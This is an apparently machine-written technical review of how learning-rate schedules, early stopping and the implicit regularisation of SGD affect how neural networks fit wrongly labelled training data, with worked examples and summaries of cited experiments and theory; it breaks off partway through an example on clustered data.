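# Learning-rate schedules, early stopping and implicit SGD regularisation as defences against label noise

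## Label noise, learning rates and early stopping: the basic ideas

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. It is mostly a problem in classification, where a neural network learns from a large set of examples, each labelled with its class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions agree with the labels. If some labels are wrong, a large network that trains for long enough will fit those too, and it then usually does worse on examples it has never seen. Researchers have devised many special remedies, such as altered loss functions and procedures that find and discard suspect examples. But the ordinary settings of a training run, which have to be chosen anyway, can also decide whether the network fits the wrong labels at all. These settings control how far the weights move at each update, whether those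 moves shrink over time, and when training ends.

A standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as trucks, birds and cats, with 50,000 training images. Its labels are reliable enough that experimenters can treat them as true and then corrupt some on purpose. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the training labels at random, which left about 30,000 images with the right label and 20,000 with a wrong one. The noise rate, ρ, is the share of labels that are wrong, here 0.4. An image with the right label is called a clean example, and an image with a wrong label is called a mislabelled example.

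### Where wrong labels come from

Careful labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so builders of large datasets pay crowd workers, scrape the web, or write rules that assign labels automatically. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) lists all three as sources of label errors. Experts make mistakes too. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets, so a rate of 40% is high but plausible. Clothing1M, a set of one million pictures from online shops in 14 classes, takes its labels from the sellers' own text. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues, 2018) cites an accuracy of 61.54% for those labels, with frequent confusion between classes such as knitwear and sweaters.

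Label errors are often far from random, and their pattern matters as much as their number. A transition matrix describes this pattern. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example whose true class is i has the label j. In symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. With c classes and noise rate ρ, an example keeps its right label with probability 1 − ρ and gets each wrong one with probability ρ/(c − 1). For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.4, these probabilities are 60% for the right label and about 4.4% for each of the nine wrong ones. Class-dependent noise, which many papers call asymmetric, makes some wrong labels more likely than others, so a dog is more likely to be labelled "cat" than "fish". In pair noise, the extreme case, all the errors in a class carry the same wrong label. Input-dependent noise varies even between examples of the same class. For example, a blurred photograph of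 a cat in long grass is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp close-up.

These differences determine how much information the labels still carry about the true class. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call noise class-preserving if corruption leaves the most probable label for every input unchanged. Symmetric noise over ten classes is class-preserving at any ρ below 90%. At 40%, the right label is still more than 13 times as common as any particular wrong one, so a network that learns the general trend still has ample evidence for the right label. Under pair noise at the same ρ, the ratio is only three to two. With input-dependent noise, most labels may be wrong for whole groups of images, even if ρ is low overall.

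Most experiments nevertheless use symmetric or class-dependent flips, because they are easy to produce. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes them as simplifying assumptions that researchers use because nobody understands well how annotators make errors. The stated percentages can also overstate the noise. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, point out that some experimenters draw the new label from all N classes, including the true one, so a nominal noise rate of ρ makes only ρ(N − 1)/N of the labels wrong. On CIFAR-10, a nominal 40% is then 36%.

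### Stochastic gradient descent and its schedules

Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. In classification this is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. It is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. If an example is mislabelled, a network that confidently predicts the true class gives the wrong label a low probability, so the loss is high even though the prediction is correct.

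Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it draws a random batch of b examples, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights the opposite way:

w ← w − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), ỹᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, f(xᵢ; w) for the network's output on example xᵢ, ỹᵢ for the given label, which may be wrong, ℓ for the loss, and η for the learning rate. The sum runs over the batch. A typical batch on CIFAR-10 holds 128 images, of which about 51 are mislabelled at ρ = 0.4, and the formula treats them the same as the rest. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, which here takes 391 updates. Runs of 100 epochs or more are common, so the network often trains on each wrong label at least 100 times.

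The learning rate need not stay the same throughout. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, a rate large enough for fast early progress is usually too large for the weights to settle precisely near a minimum of the loss, and so most practitioners reduce it according to a schedule. A step schedule cuts the rate by a fixed factor at set times: in one part of their work Tanaka and colleagues trained for 120 epochs, began at 0.2, and divided by ten after epochs 40 and 80. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly. If the rate starts at η₀ and ends at zero after T epochs, its value at epoch t is

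η(t) = ½ η₀ (1 + cos(πt/T))

Over 120 epochs from a starting rate of 0.2, the schedules compare as follows.

| Epochs completed | Constant | Step | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.187 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 120 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0 |

Many runs also begin with a warmup, a brief increase from zero to the full learning rate. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes warmup as a guard against instability from large early gradients. Warmup-stable-decay, a newer schedule in large-scale training, holds the rate constant for up to 80% of the run and lowers it only at the end. According to *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), it can match or beat the cosine schedule. People adopted all these schedules for speed and final accuracy, not to protect against wrong labels.

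### Why the true labels have to keep the score

Close agreement with the training labels is weak evidence that a network will predict well on new data, so practitioners divide their data into three sets. The training set supplies the gradients. The validation set, which the network never trains on, guides choices such as the learning rate or when to stop. The test set is used only for the final score. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) stress in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* that validation data usually come out of the training set, which leaves less to learn from, and that if the training labels are unreliable, the validation labels are too.

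With wrong labels in play, accuracy has two meanings. Clean accuracy is agreement with the true labels and noisy accuracy is agreement with the given ones. Toner and Storkey illustrate the gap with eight pictures scraped from the web as chihuahuas, of which four are in fact muffins. A classifier that recognises every chihuahua and is not fooled by the muffins has a noisy accuracy of 50%. For symmetric noise they derive an exact relation:

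noisy error = ρ + (1 − cρ/(c − 1)) × clean error

At ρ = 0.4 and ten classes, the factor in brackets is about 0.56. A perfect classifier therefore scores 60% against noisy labels, and one with a clean accuracy of 80% scores about 49%. Noisy accuracy rises linearly with clean accuracy, so a large noisy validation set can still rank models correctly under symmetric noise, even though the scores look poor. Only 60% of the training labels are right, so a network whose training accuracy exceeds 60% must have fitted some of the wrong ones. To measure how much label noise has reduced a network's accuracy, an experimenter needs correct test labels.

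### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard image-recognition networks can fit even random labels, a result that shaped later work. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained several networks with the settings they had used for the true labels. A small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

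Before this experiment, one could hope that natural images and SGD would together keep a network from fitting nonsense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats that hope as refuted, but adds that the result does not show that deep networks cannot generalise. With true labels, the same networks did well on new images. In all the CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rate started at 0.1 or 0.01 and fell by 5% each epoch, so after 100 epochs it was less than a hundredth of its initial value. The experiment thus establishes that an ordinary decaying schedule does not prevent a network from fitting wrong labels, but it does not test a rate that stays high.

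The experiment also established much of the vocabulary. Memorisation here means fitting the wrong label of a mislabelled example. Liu and colleagues sort the network's predictions on such examples into three outcomes: the true class, the given wrong label (memorised), or some other class. Baygorrea and Gomes measure the memorised fraction, which is the share of mislabelled examples for which the network predicts the given wrong label. They also correct it for chance, since a network that errs at random will sometimes predict that label. Interpolation is the end state, in which the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes count a run as interpolating once its accuracy on the given labels reaches 99.9%.

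Underfitting is the opposite failure, in which the network misses patterns in the clean examples. Ou and Zhang (2023) show this in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* with mean absolute error, a loss function that in theory resists label noise. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and with no wrong labels, a network trained with this loss reached 10.32% accuracy on the training set and 9.85% on the test set, compared with 99.97% and 71.02% for the same network trained with cross-entropy. A network that learns so little will hardly memorise anything either, so a low memorised fraction does not show on its own that training has succeeded.

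Regularisation is anything that steers training away from fitting the data too closely. It is explicit when somebody adds it, as with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data, a view that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still takes as a starting point. Even with both dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of the random labels. However, AlexNet, an older design, failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay.

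Implicit regularisation comes from the training algorithm itself. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a linear model that has more weights than examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit all the labels exactly. Every SGD update adds a multiple of some input vector to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of the inputs. The only such combination that fits all the labels is the solution with the smallest norm, or overall size, so SGD finds it without an explicit penalty on large weights. Zhang and colleagues thought this was only a small part of the explanation, because in their tests on handwritten digits a change in preprocessing raised the norm from 220 to 390 but halved the error. Implicit regularisation is harder to characterise in deep networks, but *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* finds that it strengthens with larger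 learning rates and smaller batches.

### Three defences, two of them opposed

Ordinary training settings offer three defences against memorising wrong labels. The first is to stop early. Networks tend to fit clean examples before mislabelled ones, so the weights from partway through training may be better than the final ones. The second is to keep the learning rate high, so that the weights never settle closely enough to fit individual wrong labels. The third is to use a low learning rate, so that training ends before the network fits the wrong labels.

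The *Generalization in Deep Learning* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning describes the usual form of early stopping: check the validation error after each epoch and end training when it has not improved for a set number of epochs, known as the patience. The chapter calls early stopping crucial when labels are noisy and of little use when they are clean and the classes are truly separable.

The advice on learning rates is less settled. Tanaka and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs at a constant rate. At 0.02, test accuracy was high early on and then gradually fell as the network fitted the wrong labels; at 0.2, it stayed high to the end. They concluded that a high rate prevents memorisation. But Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tried four rates between 0.01 and 0.5 at each level of noise and generally found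 that the best rate fell as the noise increased.

The two experiments differ enough that both could be right. Rolnick and colleagues used another optimiser, AdaDelta, and kept a fixed number of clean examples, adding up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each instead of corrupting existing labels. Ou and Zhang's results make the conflict harder to attribute to such differences, because they found that either raising or lowering the learning rate could make the network robust within one setup. They used a single dataset of handwritten digits, symmetric noise, cross-entropy and a constant rate within each run. Memorisation was worst at intermediate rates, and a decaying schedule that starts high and ends near zero may pass through that range.

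Ou and Zhang attribute the benefit of the high rate to the implicit regularisation of SGD and that of the low rate to slower learning. If that is correct, the two should behave differently in longer training runs. Using a low rate for a fixed number of epochs may be little more than early stopping, in which case the model would memorise the noisy labels if trained for more epochs. A high rate that works through regularisation should limit memorisation for much longer, at least until the rate is lowered.

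## Measurements of which labels a network fits first

Early stopping, high learning rates and low learning rates all rely on a network learning from its clean examples before it fits the mislabelled ones. Otherwise, stopping early would just produce a badly trained network, and a learning rate that hindered fitting the wrong labels would hinder fitting the right ones just as much. Experimenters who corrupt the labels themselves can test this assumption directly by tracking the clean and mislabelled examples separately. In most experiments the network does fit the clean examples first, but there is at least one clear exception.

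### The first evidence

Later work usually traces the observation to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), and assigned random labels to 20–80% of the training examples. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fit the random labels. They also counted the images that the network would classify differently after a change too small for a person to notice. This count rose sharply as the network began to fit the noise, a sign that its boundaries between classes had become much more intricate.

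The order in which a network fits examples does not seem to depend on its random starting point. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With the true labels, it classified many images correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. With random data, the misclassification rate varied much less between images. Real data therefore contain easy examples that a network learns early regardless of its starting point.

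Their training curves pooled clean and mislabelled examples, so they show the order only indirectly. Liu and colleagues separated the two groups in their CIFAR-10 experiment at ρ = 0.4, using a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, and it switched to the wrong labels only later. Researchers call the initial stage early learning. For a while, the network's predictions are more accurate than its training labels, so early learning is more than a delay in fitting the wrong ones.

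### A timetable for one small network

Baygorrea and Gomes measured in much more detail when networks fit each kind of label. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, on MNIST with symmetric noise. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights, with neither dropout nor weight decay. They trained it for 200 epochs in batches of 256 images, using Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each weight, at a constant learning rate of 0.001. They trained ten networks at each noise rate and, after every epoch, compared the prediction for each training image with both its true label and its given label. The table shows averages over the ten runs.

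| ρ | Mislabelled images given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when 10% memorised | Epoch when 50% memorised | Epoch when 90% memorised | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 0.4 | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 0.6 | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
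| 0.8 | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Their accuracy against the given labels was 79.0%, 59.1%, 39.3% and 20.0%, almost exactly the share of labels that were correct. Even at ρ = 0.8, where four in five labels were wrong, the network assigned most mislabelled images to their true class.

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, well before the networks had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels. They had memorised half of them by around epochs 18 to 23, but the last ones took much longer. By epoch 200 the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had fallen close to the share of correct labels in the training set. With no wrong labels, test accuracy after 200 epochs was 98.5%, against a best of 98.6%, so nearly all of the decline came from the wrong labels rather than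 from long training itself.

The epoch numbers are specific to this network and this easy dataset, and a different learning rate can shift them. The general pattern held when Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the experiment with SGD instead of Adam, with a cosine schedule, with weight decay, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In each variant, the final network was on average 36 to 40 percentage points less accurate on test images than it was at its best epoch.

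### Why clean examples lead

The usual explanation starts from the averaging in each update. Where the gradients of different examples agree, they add up; where they disagree, they cancel or dilute one another. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share another feature that also predicts the label. The average gradient is then proportional to

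(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1)

The first four entries belong to the private features and the last to the shared one. The fifth feature occurs only in a test example. The weight on the shared feature therefore moves four times as fast as the weight on any private one. In a large dataset, thousands of correctly labelled cats share features, so their gradients move the weights in the same direction. Other examples contribute little to fitting a cat labelled "truck", so the network has to fit it largely from that example's own gradient.

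Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet after giving half the training images random labels. The gradients of clean examples were more closely aligned with one another than those of mislabelled examples, and the network learned the clean examples much faster. In a separate experiment with ordinary labels, they trained a network on one image at a time. It took about as many steps to learn images that networks normally learn early as images they normally learn late. An example therefore seems to be easy because of its relation to the other examples rather than anything in the example itself.

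They also replaced the mean gradient of three small batches with the median for each weight, which discards gradients that appear in only one batch. They trained the network on a version of ImageNet in which half of the images had been replaced with random noise. With the mean, the network reached 100% training accuracy, so it had memorised the noise images too. With the median, training accuracy stayed below 50% because the network learned the real images well but hardly learned the noise images. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the experiment corrupted the images rather than the labels.

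The explanation also implies that wrong labels are more harmful when they agree with one another. The pair-noise runs of Baygorrea and Gomes support this. Every wrong label in these runs was the next digit up, so a mislabelled 3 was always a "4". At ρ = 0.4, after a single epoch, the network already predicted the next digit for about 19% of the images, whether their own labels were right or wrong, so it had learned the error as a general pattern. On the raw count it had "memorised" 21% of the wrong labels by then, but nearly all of that was agreement by chance. The network still fitted clean examples ahead of mislabelled ones, but their lead was shorter than under symmetric noise at the same rate. After correction for chance, memorisation reached 10% at epoch 6.9, compared with epoch 12.0 under symmetric noise.

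### Why the lead does not last

A clean example pulls hard on the weights only until the network has learned it. Ou and Zhang express this as a weight that the loss function implicitly gives to each example. Let sᵢ be the network's score for class i, y the given label and p the probability that the network assigns to y. The margin Δ measures how far the score of the given label exceeds those of all the other classes combined:

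Δ = s_y − log Σ_{i≠y} exp(sᵢ)

Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

−dℓ/dΔ = 1 − p

The margin's gradient with respect to the scores has the same total size for every example, so the total size of an example's loss gradient with respect to the scores varies only with 1 − p. This factor is nearly 1 when the network gives the label almost no probability, and nearly 0 when it gives the label a probability close to 1.

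Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, of which 200 are mislabelled. Partway through early learning, the network might give the labels of clean examples a probability of 0.6 and those of mislabelled examples 0.1. The pulls then total 800 × 0.4 = 320 for the clean examples and 200 × 0.9 = 180 for the mislabelled ones. Later the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.05, which would reduce the clean total to 800 × 0.02 = 16 and raise the mislabelled total slightly to 200 × 0.95 = 190. The mislabelled examples' share of the pull would then have risen from 36% to 92%, mainly because the network fits the clean examples better.

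In this example, if mislabelled examples stay at 0.1, the two totals are equal when the clean examples reach a probability of 0.775. At ρ = 0.4, they are equal when the clean examples reach only 0.4. At ρ = 0.8, the mislabelled examples have the larger total from the start, but the perceptron still learned the true class for most of them, so the totals alone don't determine which labels the network fits first. Under symmetric noise, the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so their gradients largely cancel, and even at ρ = 0.8 the right label is more than twice as common as any particular wrong one. The network can begin to fit the wrong labels one by one only after the gradients from the clean examples have shrunk.

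Measurements in deep networks agree with this account. Liu and colleagues tracked the difference between the predicted probability and the label in a ResNet-34. The differences for clean examples dominated early learning and then almost vanished. On CIFAR-10, Ou and Zhang measured the ratio of a clean example's average weight during training to that of a mislabelled example. With cross-entropy, the ratio was between 0.32 and 0.77 in five noise settings, so mislabelled examples had more weight on average in every setting.

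Mean absolute error changes the balance because its weight, p(1 − p), is small both for labels to which the network gives a very low probability and for those it has learned. In the worked example, the totals would be 192 for the clean examples and 18 for the mislabelled ones at first, then about 16 and 10, so the clean examples would keep the larger total. The ratios that Ou and Zhang measured for this loss were between 1.00 and 3.56. But they also found that a network trained on MNIST with this loss overfitted the wrong labels if training went on for long enough, so the loss can delay overfitting but doesn't rule it out.

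### When wrong labels come first

The exception comes from *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026), which studied networks trained on modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the network must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs formed the training set. For a chosen share of these training pairs, Liu and Lu replaced the correct answer with one of the 112 wrong ones at random. The networks had a single hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units. Training was full-batch, so each epoch was a single update using the whole training set.

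In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose sooner than accuracy on the right ones. The difference was not drastic, but it appeared with several optimisers, and both in large networks and in networks too small to fit all the labels. It was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Chance agreement cannot explain it, because a random wrong prediction would match an example's wrong label less than 1% of the time.

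Liu and Lu explain the result through the gradients of the two groups. Let g_c and g_n be the summed gradients of the clean and mislabelled examples, and N_c and N_n their numbers. A small full-batch step reduces the loss per example in proportion to

s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n) / N_c

s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n) / N_n

Liu and Lu found that g_c · g_n was negative at the start of training, so the two groups partly worked against each other. Both s_c and s_n were still positive, and s_n was larger. They attribute the larger s_n to the small size of the mislabelled group, which means each of its members can receive a stronger push. In small random batches, the mislabelled examples differ from one update to the next, and a push that helps fit one of them does little for another. They therefore expect the reversed order to weaken or disappear in small-batch training.

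This explanation is incomplete. Dividing by the smaller N_n also magnifies the conflict between the groups, which disadvantages the mislabelled examples. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that the groups' gradients also oppose each other at the start of training in networks that learn clean examples first. Full batches do not reverse the order by themselves either, since Liu and colleagues proved early learning for full-batch gradient descent on a linear model.

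The task probably affects which labels a network fits first. In modular addition, two correct examples with the same a and different b never have the same answer. Knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer, so the clean examples offer no simple shared pattern for the first updates to pick up. Not all arithmetic has this problem. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on ordinary sums with some wrong answers first gave the correct answer even to the mislabelled sums, and memorised the wrong answers later.

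Liu and Lu also report a similar order on MNIST, but those figures are weak evidence. With 5% of the labels wrong, a three-layer network after one epoch agreed with 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones. A network that picks the true class 2.86% of the time picks a wrong class 97.14% of the time, so if the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine classes, it will match 97.14/9 = 10.8% of them by chance. The same calculation gives 10.8% for their run with 20% wrong labels, where they measured 10.75%. After one update, the network was doing worse than guessing and had not memorised anything. By the second epoch it was right on almost half of the clean images, while its agreement with the wrong labels had dropped to about 6%, again roughly the chance level.

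Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, trained networks on 30 datasets and found that, with 40% symmetric noise, training accuracy rose faster than validation accuracy. They describe this as learning the feedback faster than the truth. But their training accuracy combines clean and mislabelled examples, so it cannot show whether the networks fitted the mislabelled examples before the clean ones.

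The modular addition result suggests that early stopping can fail badly, though perhaps only on tasks of this kind. In runs of 200,000 epochs, the networks quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, but test accuracy improved substantially only much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. A rule that triggers when validation accuracy levels off could easily stop training during this delay and keep a network that had memorised the wrong labels but not yet learned to add.

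The networks learned the rule for modular addition even though they also fitted the wrong labels. After training, Liu and Lu broke each hidden unit's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. The filtered networks could add almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training labels had been wrong. A similar filter on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, cut its accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Designing the filter requires knowing that modular addition has a periodic solution, so it is not a general remedy. With two of the three optimisers, stronger weight decay made test accuracy rise sooner. In such a task, training longer with more weight decay will probably work better than stopping early.

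## Theory of early stopping with wrong labels

Measurements show that networks usually fit clean examples before mislabelled ones, but not why a single stopping time should suit a whole dataset or whether stopping works better than other remedies. Theorists have answered both questions precisely for linear regression and a few simplified networks. Most of these models have a good stopping point, but in some an explicit penalty on the weights works better, and in others the best network has fitted every wrong label.

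### Early stopping as a filter

The simplest case is least squares, in which a linear model predicts a number and training minimises the average squared error. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses the whole training set at every step. The loss then has the shape of a bowl in many dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The curvature λ of a direction is large if the inputs vary a lot along it. Each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap between the current weight and its final value, so after t steps the fitted share is

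1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each training step closes 10% of the remaining gap in a steep direction with curvature 1 and 0.1% in a shallow direction with curvature 0.01. After 50 steps, training has fitted 99.5% of the steep direction but only 4.9% of the shallow one. After 5,000 steps, it has fitted practically all of the steep direction and 99.3% of the shallow one. Stopping at step 50 therefore filters out most of the shallow direction while keeping nearly all of the steep one.

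In this theory, wrong labels act as random error. Suppose the two classes have labels +1 and −1, and each label flips with probability ρ regardless of the input. The given label then equals (1 − 2ρ) times the true label plus an error with mean zero and variance 4ρ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.4, the factor is 0.2 and the error variance is 0.96. Shrinking the labels does no harm by itself, because the sign of the prediction still gives the right class, but fitting the error does.

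Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give a formula for the expected error of a stopped model. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let S be the strength of the true pattern in one direction, N the strength of the noise and u the fitted share. That direction then adds

S(1 − u)² + Nu²

to the squared error of the predictions on the training inputs. The first term is the part of the pattern that the model has missed, and the second is the noise it has fitted. Their sum is smallest at u = S/(S + N). Random label errors have the same N in every direction, so the best fitted share depends on how strong the pattern is there.

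Suppose N = 1, with one steep direction (S = 200), 100 shallow ones (S = 0.05 each), and the same curvatures and learning rate as before. The total error is 5.8 after 50 steps and 99.7 after 5,000, so stopping early avoids most of the error. If each shallow direction instead has S = 20, the error is about 1,811 after 50 steps and 100 after 5,000. The noise is the same in both cases, but in the second, stopping early leaves much of the true pattern unlearned.

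Early stopping therefore filters out noise when the true pattern lies mainly in steep directions and the noise is spread over many shallow ones. Systematic label errors can violate the second condition. If most blurred cats are labelled "dog", the error is a pattern too, and it may lie in a steep direction that training fits early. In Baygorrea and Gomes's pair-noise runs, networks learned part of the systematic error within one epoch, which is consistent with this.

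The same formula describes the effect of a learning-rate schedule in this model. When ηλ is small, the fitted share is close to 1 − exp(−λH), where H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the rate is counted once per epoch, 120 epochs at a constant rate of 0.2 give a sum of 24. The step schedule of Tanaka and colleagues starts at the same rate but gives 8.88, so it fits every direction about as far as the constant rate would in 44 epochs. Training at a low rate for a fixed number of epochs likewise has the same effect as stopping early at a higher rate. If a high rate has any protective effect of its own, it must come from something this model leaves out, such as the randomness of small batches.

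### Early stopping compared with ridge regression

Ridge regression limits the weights explicitly. It adds κ times their squared length to the squared error, where the penalty κ is a number that the user chooses. In a direction of curvature λ, the fitted share at the minimum is

λ/(λ + κ)

This is also close to 1 for steep directions and close to 0 for shallow ones. Ali and colleagues match the two methods by setting κ = 1/(ηt), so a longer run corresponds to a weaker penalty. The fitted shares for the two directions in the example compare as follows.

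| Steps | Stopped, λ = 1 | Stopped, λ = 0.01 | Matching κ | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% | 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 0.2 | 83.3% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 39.4% | 0.02 | 98.0% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.002 | 99.8% | 83.3% |

Early stopping separates steep directions from shallow ones more sharply than a ridge penalty does. At step 50, gradient descent has fitted the component along the steep direction almost completely, whereas the matching ridge penalty still shrinks that component by a sixth.

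The two methods nevertheless perform similarly. With κ matched in this way, Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the weights under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time, whatever the inputs. If both methods are tuned optimally and the true pattern has no preferred direction, the ratio of their average errors is between 1 and 1.22. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries part of each step over into the next. In *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) showed that momentum lowers the bound to 1.54 and narrows the range under optimal tuning to between 1 and 1.035.

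Whether early stopping or ridge regression is better depends on how the true pattern is spread across directions. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, assumed that it is spread evenly over all directions on average. Optimally tuned ridge is then the natural benchmark, because no method has a lower average error when the noise and the pattern are both Gaussian. They proved that, except in trivial cases, gradient descent without a penalty does not reach this benchmark at any stopping time. When they ran gradient descent on the ridge objective with the optimal penalty, the test error fell at every step instead of following the usual U-shaped curve, so stopping early had no benefit.

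In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption of an even spread and found that early stopping then had the advantage over ridge. For a broad class of linear problems with bounded signal-to-noise ratio, well-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, though that constant can exceed 1.69. When the true pattern lies strongly in the steep directions, ridge can be much worse even with the best penalty, and the gap widens as the dataset grows. A ridge penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also limits fitting in the steep directions, whereas gradient descent shrinks the unfitted share there exponentially as training continues. In one family of such problems, with n training examples, the error of ridge falls no faster than n^(−4/5), while the error of stopped gradient descent falls as n^(−8/9).

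The results are compatible, because an evenly spread pattern is the special case in which ridge is optimal. Real image data are probably closer to the problems Wu and colleagues study, since early learning suggests that much of the true pattern lies in directions that training fits quickly. But this argument is an analogy from linear models, and the constant factor in their theorem means that ridge could still do modestly better.

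Early stopping also has a weakness unrelated to wrong labels. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with one important direction and at least n² very weak ones. Whenever full-batch gradient descent is stopped, its error falls no faster than n^(−0.2) as n grows. A single pass of SGD with a decaying learning rate reaches an error of order (log n)/n. This gap remains even if every label is exact, because gradient descent misses part of the pattern.

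### A guarantee for clustered data

Neural networks are not linear, but their outputs change almost linearly when the weights change slightly. The Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight, then plays the role that the inputs play in a linear model. Training can quickly change the combinations of outputs that correspond to the Jacobian's large singular values, but it changes those that correspond to small ones slowly. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) uses this to prove that early stopping works for a network with one hidden layer.

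The theorem applies to inputs of length 1 that fall into K clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance r of its cluster's centre, and all the examples in a cluster have the same true class. A class may consist of several clusters, so the classes need not be separable by a straight line. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. In every cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong. The errors need not be random, so the theorem also covers pair noise.

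The network minimises the squared error by full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate, and only the weights of the hidden layer change. If the clusters are tight enough, the hidden layer is wide enough and

ρ ≤ δ/8

then with high probability the network has a good stopping point. There it assigns the true class to every input within r of a cluster centre, including all the mislabelled training examples. The required width and number of steps depend on the number of clusters and the arrangement of their centres, but not on the number of training examples.

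A cluster of five examples shows why this works. Suppose the true label is +1 and one example has the label −1, so that the given labels are (1, 1, 1, 1, −1). They are the sum of their average and what is left over:

(0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) + (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −1.6)

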